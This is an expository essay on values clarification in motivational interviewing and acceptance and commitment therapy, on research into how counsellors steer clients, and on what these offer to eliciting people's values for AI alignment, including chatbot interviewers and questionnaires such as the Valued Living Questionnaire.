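# Values-Clarification and Motivational-Interviewing Chatbots, and What They Offer to Value Elicitation for AI

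## Two therapies that work with a client's values, and why they matter to AI research

Values clarification is any structured exercise that helps a person identify, describe or rank what matters to them. Two therapies use it heavily. In motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style best known from the treatment of addiction, the counsellor helps an ambivalent client voice their own reasons for a particular change. In acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a behavioural therapy, people learn to act on chosen values while difficult thoughts and feelings are present. Developers have built chatbots for both. More recently, some AI researchers have taken up a related task, value elicitation, which means drawing out people's values in a form that can guide an AI system's behaviour. They have also begun to use chatbots to conduct the interviews.

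Therapists and AI researchers both find that few people have a usable answer ready when asked what they value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a study in which a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans, reports that people asked for their values usually answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans. One participant began with "Abortion is murder". A designer could not work out from that position how an assistant should talk to a frightened girl who has asked for advice. The paper reports the same problem with written submissions to Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 exercise in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The shared "values" it produced included that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing.

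An interviewer's follow-up questions help a person say more, but they also hint at what kind of answer would be welcome, so they may change what the person says. Steering here means any such influence, intended or not. Psychologists have found it even in recordings of a counsellor who meant to avoid it.

### Motivational interviewing

MI descends from the client-centred therapy of the American psychologist Carl Rogers. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) told counsellors to accept whatever a client expressed, without approval or disapproval, and to refrain from persuasion. MI counsellors keep this acceptance but steer the conversation towards change. SAMHSA, the US federal agency for addiction and mental health, publishes the standard American manual for addiction counsellors, *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), which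 starts from the premise that ambivalence is normal. A smoker who knows the risks and keeps smoking wants both to quit and to continue, and he will voice both wishes. His statements in favour of changing are called change talk, and those in favour of staying as he is are called sustain talk. If the counsellor argues for change, the client predictably argues against it, so the counsellor tries to get the client to make the case for change himself.

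An invented conversation shows how. Ray smokes twenty a day and has come to a clinic because his doctor told him to. The counsellor begins with an open question, one that can't be answered with yes or no: "What do cigarettes do for you?" Ray says that the smoke break is the only ten minutes of his shift when nobody wants anything from him, and that he has no plans to stop. This is sustain talk. The counsellor doesn't argue and offers a reflection, a restatement of what the client has said: "It's the one bit of quiet you get." Ray agrees, then mentions that on Saturday he went straight from a night shift to his daughter's football match, coughed all the way through it, and saw her notice. This is change talk, in the form of a reason. The counsellor replies with an affirmation, which names something the client did without giving the counsellor's own opinion: "You'd been up all night and you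 still went." The counsellor then asks another open question, about what those Saturdays mean to him. Ray says that his own father never turned up to anything, and that he wants his daughter to look up and see him there. "So that bit of quiet is hard to give up," the counsellor says, "and you want to be on the touchline for her without the cough." Ray says he needs to do something about it before next season, which is change talk again, this time in the form of a need.

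The counsellor's last remark is a double-sided reflection. SAMHSA advises counsellors to acknowledge the sustain talk first, then add the change talk, joining the two with "and". The remark also places the smoking next to something Ray cares about, so that he can feel the conflict between them. Counsellors call this developing discrepancy. QuitlineNC, North Carolina's service for people giving up tobacco, offers a script in which the clinician observes that the patient sounds devoted to his family and then asks how his smoking is affecting the children.

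Reflection is difficult because a counsellor who adds meaning to what a client said is guessing. A client who says "I drink because I am lonely" may have lost a spouse, or may find it hard to make friends. The manual tells the counsellor to choose the most likely meaning, say it back, and watch whether the client accepts or corrects it. At the end of a longer summary, the counsellor asks whether anything is missing. An interviewer who isn't trying to change anyone could use both habits, since each gives the speaker a chance to reject the interviewer's interpretation.

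Such an interviewer could not borrow the counsellor's way of choosing what to reflect. Of the two things Ray said matter to him, the counsellor asked about his daughter, which led away from cigarettes, and never about his wish to be left alone for ten minutes. SAMHSA openly describes the counsellor's task as evoking change talk and selectively reinforcing it. That is defensible in a stop-smoking clinic. Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, cite evidence that a greater proportion of change talk goes with a reduction in risky behaviour, and they describe MI's overall effects on substance use as small to moderate, and variable. But selective reinforcement gives a lopsided account of what Ray values.

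### Acceptance and commitment therapy

ACT aims to build psychological flexibility, a broader aim than a single change of habit. *The Six Core Processes of ACT*, an undated guide from ACT's professional body, the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, defines it as being in full contact with the present moment, and persisting in a behaviour or changing it according to what serves one's values. Therapists work on it through six processes, which Han and Kim (2022) describe in *The Effects of Internet-Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy on Process Measures*. Acceptance is openness to unwanted thoughts and emotions as they are. Cognitive defusion is stepping back from a thought to weaken its hold, for instance by saying "I am having the thought that I am no good" instead of "I am no good". Being present is voluntary, flexible attention to what is happening now. Self-as-context, which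 Han and Kim call the observing self, is looking at one's experiences from the position of the one who has them, and becoming less attached to one's life story. Values are what clients connect their behaviour to so that their lives have meaning. Committed action is building habits that fit those values.

In this scheme the other processes serve the last two. A client practises acceptance, for example, so that fear or shame will no longer determine what he does. Hayes, Strosahl and Wilson (2012), in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, the textbook by the therapy's founders, write that when people lose touch with their values, social conformity, avoidance, and attempts to please or placate others come to control their behaviour.

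ACT therapists use the word "values" in a narrow sense. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science defines values as "chosen qualities of purposive action". A person can complete a goal but can't complete a value. For Ray, giving up cigarettes by September is a goal. Being an attentive father is a value, which he can act on this afternoon without ever finishing it. McLoughlin and Roche (2023), in *ACT*, add that values in this sense resemble adverbs. Kindness and integrity qualify, but money and areas of life such as family do not. MI counsellors use the word more loosely, and the SAMHSA manual lists good health and staying out of jail among the things a client might consider important. The stricter usage can help AI research because an assistant learns almost nothing about how to advise Ray if he says only that he values "family". Klingefjord and colleagues make the same complaint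 about one-word values such as "freedom".

The word "chosen" in the definition also matters, because therapists try to weaken choices that rest on avoidance or social compliance. The association's examples of suspect reasoning are "I should value X", "A good person would value Y" and "My mother wants me to value Z". Someone interviewed about their values can also want to please the interviewer, so the warning applies equally to the interviewer's influence.

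In a common exercise, people imagine how they would like others to describe them. Koçarslan, Aslan-Genç and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Effects of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy in Children with ADHD*, used a version called the lifetime achievement award with twenty children aged 9 to 13 in Istanbul. Each child imagined receiving an award, thought about what they would want people to say of them, and then picked personally meaningful values from a child-friendly list. This took five minutes of a twenty-minute session. The exercise quickly moves people beyond slogans, because tributes tend to describe how someone behaved. It is also slightly at odds with the warning about compliance, since a child who pictures an admiring audience may choose what a good person would value, and a printed list limits the choice further. The researchers measured blood oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex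 before and after the session, with no comparison group, and did not test whether the chosen values were the children's own.

This gap exists across ACT research. Han and Kim pooled nine randomised trials of internet-based ACT that measured how far people lived by their values. They found a small gain over control groups, about 0.28 of a standard deviation, but it disappeared in the two trials where the control group received another active programme. On the earlier step of helping people work out what their values are, McLoughlin and Roche conclude that there is "virtually no research". ACT therefore offers anyone looking for a proven elicitation technique many ingenious exercises, but very little evidence about which of them work.

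### What elicitation for AI is for

AI companies mostly train their models to do what the user or operator asks, within limits. Klingefjord and colleagues think this is not enough. Their example is a model that faithfully helps a campaigner win votes and, under competitive pressure, produces persuasion so effective that it damages public debate. They want developers to train models on what people care about, in three steps: eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into an "alignment target", and training a model on that target. An alignment target is a data structure that engineers can turn into a training objective. Klingefjord and colleagues say, among other things, that it should be detailed enough to guide behaviour in a particular situation, and that the people the model affects should recognise and endorse the values in it.

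A therapist aims to help the client change or feel better. Value elicitation can succeed without either, as long as it records the person's values accurately and the person endorses the record.

If Ray gives up smoking, his counsellor has done well, even if talking about his daughter made a passing sentiment seem central to his life during the appointment. For a value elicitor, that exaggeration is an error, and an AI system that relied on the record would repeat it in its advice. If Ray instead thinks it over and decides that his ten minutes of peace are worth the cough, the clinic has failed with him, but an elicitor who recorded his decision correctly has done the job. The consequences also fall on different people. Ray lives with the results of his own counselling and can come back next week to say that it went wrong, whereas an alignment target drawn from a few hundred interviews may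 shape a model's replies to people who never took part.

A person may also endorse an inaccurate description of their values, such as a flattering one that the interviewer largely wrote. Both endorsement and accuracy are hard to check. Accuracy has no outside standard, because people partly form their values while talking about them. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a better idea of what was important to them, and count this in the method's favour. They may be right, but participants would also report this if the interviewer had supplied some of the idea, and a survey at the end of the interview cannot distinguish the two cases. They concede that their method is susceptible to bias from the model that runs it.

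### Scripted, hybrid and generative chatbots

How well anyone can predict a chatbot's effect on a person's answers depends on its design. In a scripted chatbot, people wrote every line, and fixed rules determine which line comes next. A supervisor can therefore read the whole script and remove leading questions before anyone uses it. But the chatbot can handle only what its writers anticipated.

Hybrid chatbots, such as the smoking-cessation chatbot TAMI built by Borsari and colleagues, combine fixed structure with machine learning. TAMI's developers planned twelve sessions on topics such as the pros and cons of smoking or setting a quit date. Statistical models trained on counselling transcripts and social-media posts identify the topic of a user's message and check it for change talk, and decision trees then select an MI-style response. Other developers programmed the evocative questions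 themselves and let ChatGPT compose the reflections between them. Developers still control the possible paths through the conversation in these systems, but a misread message can send the user down the wrong one. Nine TAMI users interviewed after a pilot trial liked the anonymity and the reminders but complained of glitches, misunderstandings and poor rapport.

In a fully generative chatbot, a large language model composes every reply under written instructions. Klingefjord and colleagues' 2024 study used such a chatbot as an interviewer, running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Its instructions let the model choose among several strategies: ask what the person pays attention to when choosing, ask what good thing a rule is meant to protect, ask for a story from the person's life, or ask about somebody they admire. Such an interviewer can follow up a remark that a scriptwriter would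 not have predicted, and it may ask different questions of two people who opened with the same slogan. But no supervisor can read its replies beforehand, so researchers who want to know whether it steers people have to examine the transcripts afterwards or run an experiment comparing people who talk to it with people who do not.

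## How counsellors steer clients: Carl Rogers's recordings and the design of motivational interviewing

Psychologists searched counsellors' transcripts for signs that they were steering clients decades before anyone did the same with a chatbot. One of the counsellors they studied was Carl Rogers, who recorded his sessions and tried unusually hard to keep his own influence out of them.

Arnold (2014), in *Behind the Mirror*, traces Rogers's thinking about influence from his 1942 book *Counseling and Psychotherapy* onwards. Rogers thought that a counsellor who chose the topics would stop clients from saying what they wanted to say, and he worried about the counsellor's "persuasive powers". He ruled out both persuasion and interpretation, which made his approach more neutral than that of the Freudians of his day. The counsellor could clarify, but only by using what the client had already said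 to sharpen an insight the client had already reached. By 1946, in a book with Jonathan Wallen for people counselling returned soldiers, Rogers had limited the counsellor to accepting remarks with "yes" or "I see" and reflecting the feeling in them.

Rogers meant this acceptance to cover every remark a client made. Four decades later, in *Client centered therapy*, Rogers (1986) still asked for an accepting attitude towards "whatever the client is at that moment", which he called unconditional positive regard. This claim can be partly tested with recordings, because if the regard is unconditional, the warmth and empathy of the counsellor's replies should not depend on what the client has just said.

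### Truax's test

The psychologist Charles Truax ran the test in *Reinforcement and Non-reinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966). Using recordings from one long, successful therapy that Rogers had conducted, he distinguished nine classes of client behaviour. He then examined whether the empathy, warmth or directiveness of Rogers's replies varied with how much of each behaviour the client had just shown. It did for five classes: insight, finer distinctions among feelings, clear rather than ambiguous speech, talk that stayed on the client's problems, and a style of expression like Rogers's own. Four of these five became more frequent as the therapy went on. Of the four classes to which Rogers had responded evenly, three did not become more frequent.

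Truax explained the pattern by reinforcement, in which a rewarding consequence makes a behaviour more likely. On this account, the client found Rogers's warmth pleasant, received more of it after certain kinds of remark, and so made more of those remarks. Rogers denied reinforcing clients in this way. Miller, one of the founders of MI, thinks it quite possible for a counsellor to respond conditionally without being aware of it (*Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, 2012).

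The finding challenged the central claim of Rogers's theory, that clients grow by their own resources once they feel accepted. If Truax was right, Rogers's acceptance was conditional, and the client was learning from those conditions how a good client talks. Rogers's selective response to clients who spoke in a style like his own is the most awkward part of the finding for anyone who wants a faithful record of a person's values, because some of the wording in such a record may be the interviewer's.

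But Truax studied one therapist with one client, and nobody varied Rogers's replies to test their effect. A client who was getting better might well have shown more insight anyway. Rogers had predicted in 1942 that once clients release their negative feelings, positive feelings follow, and then insight, without the counsellor doing anything to produce it. His theory and Truax's therefore predict the same upward trend. The three classes that stayed flat favour Truax a little, but a defender of Rogers could say that those things don't change when people recover.

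The selective replies also have a more innocent explanation. Therapists find it hard to show empathy with a remark they don't understand. If the client speaks vaguely, the reply will probably be vague or ask for clarification, and a rater may score it as less empathic, though the therapist cares just as much. Brodley, a practitioner of the non-directive approach, defends it in *Client-Centered Therapy* and describes the typical reply as a way of asking the client "is this what you mean?" In her view, the therapist's intention to understand makes the reply client-centred. Different therapists could therefore use the same sentence as a genuine check or as a technique.

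Her account explains how Rogers could sincerely deny the charge, but it doesn't rebut Truax, who was measuring what happened in the conversation. A therapist who intends only to understand may still understand some remarks better than others, and so encourage the client to make more remarks of that kind.

### From "mm-hmm" to moral values

Joel Greenspoon's 1955 experiment on verbal conditioning had the control that Truax lacked. Greenspoon asked people to say words one at a time and murmured "mm-hmm" after each plural noun. Caracena (1963), in *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy*, describes the procedure, in which the experimenter measures how often the response occurs, introduces the murmur, withdraws it after many repetitions, and measures again. People said more plural nouns when the murmur followed them, and Caracena thought Greenspoon had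 clearly demonstrated learning. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote more generally that an interviewer can shape what people say "by very slight reinforcements and punishments" (*Cumulative Record*, chapter 19, posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation in 2023).

The murmur closely resembles the "yes" and "I see" that Rogers and Wallen had recommended as safe. But its effects were less dependable than Skinner's remark suggests. Salzinger and Pisoni (1958) found that it led patients with schizophrenia to make more emotional statements, but the number fell back to the level of a control group as soon as the murmuring stopped. Caracena suspected that the effect depends largely on what people take the sound to mean. Greenspoon's participants were doing what looked like a learning task, so they may have heard "mm-hmm" as "correct".

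Caracena used this result to distinguish elicitation from learning, which are easily confused. If a therapist says "Tell me more about that", the client will probably do so, and the remark has elicited the topic. The client has learned only if they later become more likely to raise the topic unprompted, or more responsive to the same prompt. Edward Murray's 1956 analysis of another of Rogers's cases, known as Herbert Bryan, shows why the distinction matters. Murray found that the kinds of statement Rogers mildly approved of became more common during the therapy, and the kinds he disapproved of became rarer. The number of approvals in an hour correlated at 0.97 with the share of statements that were of the approved kinds. But the approvals also became more frequent, so the client may only have been answering more prompts. The same doubt applies to the rising trends Truax found.

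Caracena looked for learning directly by analysing 72 recordings of early interviews at a university counselling centre. He concentrated on statements of dependency, in which clients expressed a wish for help or support. Clients tended to continue with such a statement when the therapist took it up and to drop it when the therapist avoided it. Over the hour, clients whose therapists usually took up the topic did not become significantly more likely to raise it themselves, though the trend ran in the expected direction. Irene Waskow's 1962 experiment gave a similar result. She answered different people by reflecting the feeling in their remarks, the content, or both. They produced more of whatever she reflected, but there was little sign that this became a growing habit across the interviews.

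This result is disappointing for a theory of how therapy works, since therapists hope that what happens in the session will last. It should reassure an interviewer who is recording values less, because the record consists of what people said while the interviewer was there, and a prompt that works for thirty seconds is enough to determine which topics go into it. Caracena's therapists shaped what their clients talked about in the session, whether or not the clients learned anything.

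David Rosenthal's *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955) raised the possibility that therapists have a more lasting effect on patients, by changing their values. Rosenthal tested twelve patients' moral values concerning sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment, and compared their answers with their therapists'. Patients rated as improved had moved towards their therapist's values. Later researchers called this value convergence.

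The result comes from only twelve patients and has at least two possible explanations. Patients may absorb the outlook of someone they trust and talk to every week. Or judges may rate patients as improved partly because those patients now hold views a therapist would find sensible. In that case, the therapist may not have changed anyone's views, and the bias is in what counts as improvement. Either explanation would be a problem for an elicitor who treats participants' reports of greater clarity as a sign of success.

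### Selective response as a method

Rogers wanted to avoid influencing what clients decided, but William Miller, who first described MI in 1983, wanted to use that influence to help problem drinkers. MI therefore has counsellors deliberately do something close to what Truax accused Rogers of doing unknowingly. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing*, still describe MI's purpose as strengthening the client's own motivation and commitment.

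The counsellor makes this selection at nearly every point where she has a choice. She asks open questions about the benefits of changing. When the client offers change talk, she asks for more detail or an example, reflects it, affirms any effort it describes, and later includes it in her summary. She acknowledges sustain talk respectfully, because ignoring it would make the client insist on it, but she doesn't ask him to elaborate or give him occasion to defend it. That is why the counsellor never asked Ray, the invented smoker, about his ten minutes of quiet.

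*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a review of how short counselling sessions affect drinkers, describes the hypothesis behind motivational interviewing, that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. Miller connects it with Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes, and with Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. People who argue for a position on an important matter tend to move towards it, as long as they don't feel forced to argue for it.

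A trial in New Zealand compared this method with something close to Rogers's. Sellman and colleagues (2001) gave people with alcohol dependence their usual treatment, either alone or with MI or non-directive client-centred counselling. Counsellors listened in much the same way in both methods, and the main difference was that in MI they tried to draw out change talk. Six months later, the MI group had significantly lower rates of heavy drinking than the client-centred group, which had done no better than the group given only the usual treatment. Unlike in Truax's case, researchers had set the counsellors' behaviour in advance. The trial shows that a directional method can affect what people do, but it cannot separate the effect of selective reflection from that of other differences in how a counsellor with a goal behaves.

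*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports on recordings of 66 MI sessions with patients with schizophrenia, in which researchers coded each therapist statement and the patient's next statement. When the therapist asked about not taking medication, 58 per cent of the replies were sustain talk and 8 per cent were change talk. Reflections showed the same pattern. Change talk usually came in response to reflections about taking the medication, while reflections about not taking it were the main source of sustain talk. Affirmations, which the researchers had expected to encourage change talk, led to a neutral statement nine times out of ten.

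Miller hypothesised that the counsellor's skill affects the client's speech, which in turn affects the client's later behaviour. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, distinguish this technical component from a relational one, which consists of qualities such as empathy. Molly Magill and colleagues tested both in a meta-analysis published in full in 2018. In *The long view of meta-analysis*, presented at a conference on brief interventions for alcohol, Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017) reported that they had found 36 primary studies with 3,025 participants.

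The results support parts of the chain. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, counsellors who used more of the recommended skills heard much more change talk. They also heard considerably more sustain talk, which the theory had not predicted. When Magill and colleagues looked at proportions, they found that a higher share of recommended behaviour was weakly associated with a higher share of change talk. Advising, confronting and directing were associated with more sustain talk but not with more change talk.

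The total amount of change talk did not predict outcomes. A higher proportion of change talk was associated with behaviour change, and more sustain talk with somewhat worse results. The researchers found no support for the relational component. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which includes a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, also points to the importance of reducing sustain talk rather than encouraging change talk. A study of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents by Baer and colleagues does too. Statements about not wanting or not being able to change came up only about once every eight minutes, yet they strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later.

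These are mostly correlations, so they don't establish whether the counsellor is influencing the client or the client is influencing the counsellor. A client who has nearly decided to stop drinking will produce little sustain talk and give the counsellor plenty to affirm. A talkative client will produce more talk of every kind and give the counsellor more to reflect. Still, the rise in both kinds of talk is encouraging for an interviewer who isn't trying to change anyone, because open questions and reflections seem mainly to get people talking. The bias towards one side is a smaller effect, which such an interviewer might hope to remove while still getting people to talk.

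### When a counsellor should steer

Miller's 2012 paper is about how and when to avoid steering a client. He uses "equipoise" to mean a deliberate decision not to favour any of the client's options. He distinguishes it from equanimity, the calm, unpushy manner he wants MI counsellors to have at all times, since a counsellor can be calm while steering a client towards sobriety. Equipoise applies to a particular choice, and Miller insists that counsellors decide consciously whether to adopt it, because otherwise they may favour an option by accident.

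His cases run from someone deciding whether to have children to a sex offender contemplating new victims. He is sure that the decision about children is none of his business. He feels "a little more swayed" by an adolescent who is wondering whether to use condoms. He is ready to steer a man who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine, particularly in an addiction clinic, where people expect it of him. A drunk driver endangers others, and the case of a soldier who plays Russian roulette is even more urgent.

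For cases in the middle of this range, Miller borrows a test from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help to pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would accept that the counsellor has no opinion about this client's choice. The test adds the view of someone outside the consulting room, and it handles the drunk driver well. It is weaker where the public is intolerant. A waitress might have firm views on whether a stranger should have children or leave a religion, and a counsellor would be wrong to act on them. The test works best when the client's choice threatens serious harm, which suggests that the harm is the main reason for the counsellor to take a side.

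Brodley would not accept Miller's range. For a client-centred therapist, the client is the authority on his own experience, and the therapist already has more power than is good for either of them. Directing the client adds to that power. She writes that the premises of the approach rule out directiveness, even when it might help a particular client. The therapist may give advice or use a technique from another therapy only if the client asks for it.

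MI's defenders can rightly answer that the client makes the final decision and that the arguments for change are his own. But this doesn't fully resolve the worry, because the client hasn't chosen which of his arguments he will spend the hour rehearsing, and the method depends on his not feeling pushed. Influence he doesn't notice is harder to refuse than advice. A counsellor could reduce the problem by telling the client at the start that she works for a stop-smoking service and hopes he will stop. In Ray's clinic, clients can already learn some of this from the sign on the door.

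The better argument for Miller's position is that counsellors may steer clients even when they try not to, as Rogers did if he responded selectively. This holds even if Truax was wrong about reinforcement, since Caracena's recordings show that clients stay on a topic when the therapist takes it up and leave it when he doesn't. A counsellor has to take up something, so Miller's demand that she at least know which direction she favours seems more honest than a claim to have none.

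His advice is harder to apply to an interviewer with no particular decision in view. Miller says equipoise makes no sense until there is a goal to be in equipoise about. Someone considering parenthood has two options, and a counsellor can compare how much attention each gets. An open question such as "What matters to you?" has no fixed set of answers to compare in this way. If Ray mentions his daughter, his ten minutes of quiet and his late father, the interviewer can ask a follow-up question about each, but she can't balance them against a value he would have mentioned only if she had asked something else.

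### The trouble with exploring both sides

When a client has two options, counsellors usually maintain equipoise by using a decisional balance. The Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* defines this as a technique for counselling neutrally by exploring the pros and cons of a change equally. Benjamin Franklin described a version in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked his advice about a hard decision. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, noted reasons for and against as they occurred to him over three or four days, and then struck out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides until he saw where the balance lay.

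The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned the idea into a formal procedure in 1977, and counsellors now commonly use a table with four boxes. Ray would fill in what he likes about smoking, what he dislikes about it, what he would gain by stopping and what he would lose. The counsellor would then give the boxes equal attention, asking him to elaborate on the ten minutes of quiet as readily as on the touchline, reflecting both and including both in her summary. Miller says the counsellor still uses all the skills of MI but applies each one to both sides. He and Stephen Rollnick, MI's other founder, provisionally decided that this was no longer MI, though Miller adds that the name matters less than doing the right thing for the client.

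Early MI counsellors often used the decisional balance to encourage change as well, on the theory that ambivalent people need to explore their ambivalence. Two trials did not support this theory. Collins and Carey (2005) randomly assigned 131 college students who drank at risky levels to a decisional balance in person, a written one, or an assessment alone. Neither version affected drinking. Carey and colleagues (2006) then tested MI with and without the exercise among 509 heavy drinkers. MI alone reduced drinking, but MI with the decisional balance did no better than the control condition, and the researchers noted that filling it in had reminded students of what they liked about drinking.

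LaBrie and colleagues (2006) found that students drank less after a decisional balance exercise, but their interviewers had then explored only the reasons for drinking less, so the trial is poor evidence for the even-handed version. Two later meta-analyses of programmes for student drinkers reached opposite conclusions about including the exercise, and most of the studies they pooled were not designed to isolate its effect. The case against the exercise therefore rests more on the direct comparisons than on the pooled figures.

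Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) ran four experiments that help to explain the disappointing trials. They asked people to consider the good and bad consequences of pursuing a real goal of their own. People who were still deciding became less committed to the goal, while those who had already decided became more committed, apparently because the question made them defend their choice. Nigg and colleagues (1997) had seen something similar at a fitness centre. A telephone call about the pros and cons of continuing to attend helped members keep going, compared with a call about smoking or no call.

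These results changed the advice to counsellors. In the 2013 edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick separated MI from the decisional balance and warned against using that exercise with ambivalent clients when the aim is change. The decisional balance remains suitable when the counsellor wants to stay neutral, for example with someone deciding whether to donate a kidney. Success then means a decision the client can live with, and thinking through the drawbacks beforehand may spare them regret.

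If students remember what they enjoy about drinking and become less keen to cut down, that is a setback for a clinic, but an elicitor may now have a more complete list of what they care about. Their falling commitment does not by itself show that the questions distorted anything. The trials' results for people who had already decided are more worrying, because their commitment rose when they were asked the same balanced questions. Even a neutral interviewer could therefore get two quite different accounts of how much a goal mattered by asking the same person a week before a decision and a week after it.

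### Whether any interview can be neutral

A textbook from Macmillan notes that Rogers conceded that nobody can be totally non-directive. An interviewer can still do a good deal to be neutral, because "neutral" can describe her intention, her conduct or her effect on the person. Brodley's standard is intention, which only the therapist can vouch for. Conduct is easier to inspect, because an observer can count how often an interviewer reflects each side of a dilemma, asks about it or leaves it out of a summary. Researchers have developed detailed coding schemes for counsellors and now apply them to chatbots too.

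Even when a counsellor asks balanced questions, the answers may lean one way. In the 66 sessions about medication, therapists sometimes asked two-sided questions, which invited the patient to speak for and against taking it. Change talk followed 36 per cent of the time and sustain talk 19 per cent. Perhaps most of the patients favoured their medication, or perhaps they knew the therapist hoped they would take it and so didn't hear the question as balanced. The percentages fit either explanation, and even very careful wording would not rule out the second.

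An interviewer's effect would be fully neutral if the person gave the same answers they would have given without the interviewer, but for many questions about values, the person would have had no answer without the interviewer. Ray may never have put into words that he wanted his daughter to look up and see him. The counsellor didn't invent the wish, but her questions helped him put it into words, and they were part of the reason he said it before he had finished explaining about the quiet.

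Differences between interviewers are easier to measure. Researchers can still use Waskow's 1962 design, which randomly assigns people to interviewers with different habits of reflection and then compares what they say. If people who talk to one interviewer keep naming achievement as a value and people who talk to another keep naming family, the difference comes from steering, whichever answer is closer to the truth. This comparison would not detect an influence common to all the interviews, such as people's wish to please whoever is asking. Detecting that requires another group who answer the same questions about their values without having had the conversation. Researchers have begun to make this comparison for conversations with language models.

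## Questionnaires and card sorts that measure personal values

Researchers who suspect an interviewer of steering people need a second record of those people's values to compare with the interview. Psychologists have several instruments that could provide one, but an instrument with good statistics may still measure something other than what the researcher needs. What people value, how far they live by those values and whether the values are really their own are separate questions, and none of the common instruments covers all three well.

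### The values card sort

William Miller and colleagues at the University of New Mexico published the personal values card sort in 2001, and MI counsellors still use it. The client receives 83 cards, each with the name of a value and a few words of explanation, and sorts them into piles for "not important", "important" and "very important". The client can add missing values on blank cards. The client then picks a handful of cards from the "very important" pile and ranks them, and the counsellor asks why each value matters and how the client's drinking or smoking fits with it.

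The pack includes a card for solitude, so Ray, the invented smoker who valued his ten minutes of quiet, could have put that card in the top pile without encouragement from his counsellor. Every client sees the same cards, which removes one way for the counsellor to influence the answers, but the counsellor still decides which of the top cards to discuss at length. The pack can also suggest values that a client would never have mentioned.

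ACT therapists use similar lists. A worksheet from the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse lists 58 values and has two blank lines. Students mark each value as very, quite or not so important and then choose their top six. The entries describe ways of behaving, such as being supportive or trustworthy, whereas the MI pack also has cards for wealth and fame.

Neither exercise produces a total score, so the usual reliability statistics don't apply. A researcher could ask people to repeat the sort two weeks later and count how many top cards stayed the same. But Miller's group designed the cards to start a conversation, and a counsellor may be content if the client changes his mind during it.

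### The Valued Living Questionnaire

In *The Valued Living Questionnaire*, Wilson, Sandoz and colleagues made a first attempt to measure "valued living", by which they mean how much people are in touch with their chosen values in everyday life. The questionnaire (VLQ) covers ten areas: family, intimate relationships, parenting, friendship, work, education, recreation, spirituality, citizenship and physical well-being. People rate the importance of each area from 1 to 10, then use the same scale to rate how consistent their actions have been with their values in that area over the past week.

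The researchers multiply the two ratings for each area and take the mean of the ten products:

Composite = (I₁ × C₁ + I₂ × C₂ + … + I₁₀ × C₁₀) ÷ 10

Here I is importance and C is consistency. Suppose Ray rates parenting 9 for importance and 3 for consistency, because he has missed most of his daughter's matches. The product is 27. He rates spirituality 3 for importance but 9 for consistency, because he drives his mother to church every Sunday and stays for the service, so that product is also 27. If the products for his other eight areas add up to 326, the total is 380 and his composite, the mean of the ten products, is 38.

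The composite cannot distinguish a value that Ray neglects from a minor one that he serves very well. If he swapped the two pairs of ratings, he would become an attentive father with a neglected faith and still score 38. The formula also favours people who value many things. Suppose someone rates three areas 10 for importance and the other seven 1, and rates her consistency at 10 in all of them. She lives perfectly by everything she cares about, but she scores only 37, slightly less than Ray.

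Therapists avoid these problems by looking at the two ratings separately. According to *Nurses valued domains of living*, the developer suggests looking for areas with an importance of 9 or 10 and a consistency of 6 or lower, a rule that flags Ray's parenting but not his churchgoing. Research also favours separate scores. *Improvements in Depression and Mental Health After Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (Bramwell and Richardson, 2017) followed 33 patients through ACT at a community clinic in the south of England. Patients whose consistency scores rose more tended to show larger falls in depression (a correlation of −0.50) and in general distress (−0.56). Changes in importance had no significant relationship with either. With so few patients and no control group, the study can't show whether acting on their values made people feel better or feeling better made it easier to act on them.

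The composite's reliability is adequate. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to different items agree more closely, was 0.65 and 0.74 when 57 students completed the VLQ twice, and 0.77 among 253 students in a second study. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The first group's two attempts were one or two weeks apart, and the composite's retest reliability was 0.75, where 1 would mean identical scores. *Validation of the Chinese version of the Valued Living Questionnaire* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the original questionnaire's retest reliability as 0.90 for the importance ratings and 0.58 for the consistency ratings. The difference makes sense if people's values are more stable from week to week than how well they live by them.

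The evidence that the composite measures valued living is weaker. Students with higher composites reported less depression (a correlation of −0.26) and more vitality (0.27). They also reported less avoidance of unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which ACT regards as the main obstacle to valued living, but that correlation was only −0.14. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the correlations may have been low because their sample was mostly healthy young women who already said they lived by their values.

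They also point out that anyone can give every area a 10. In the second study, the average importance rating was almost 9. Song and colleagues also found very high ratings among 280 psychiatric patients in China, 46 per cent of whom gave physical well-being the highest possible importance. The patients had trouble using the ten points consistently. At 85 steps on the rating scales, the higher number did not reliably indicate more of what was being rated. Merging the ten points into five reduced these to 23, although some of the fall was inevitable because a shorter scale has fewer steps. Eight of the twenty ratings worked differently for men and women.

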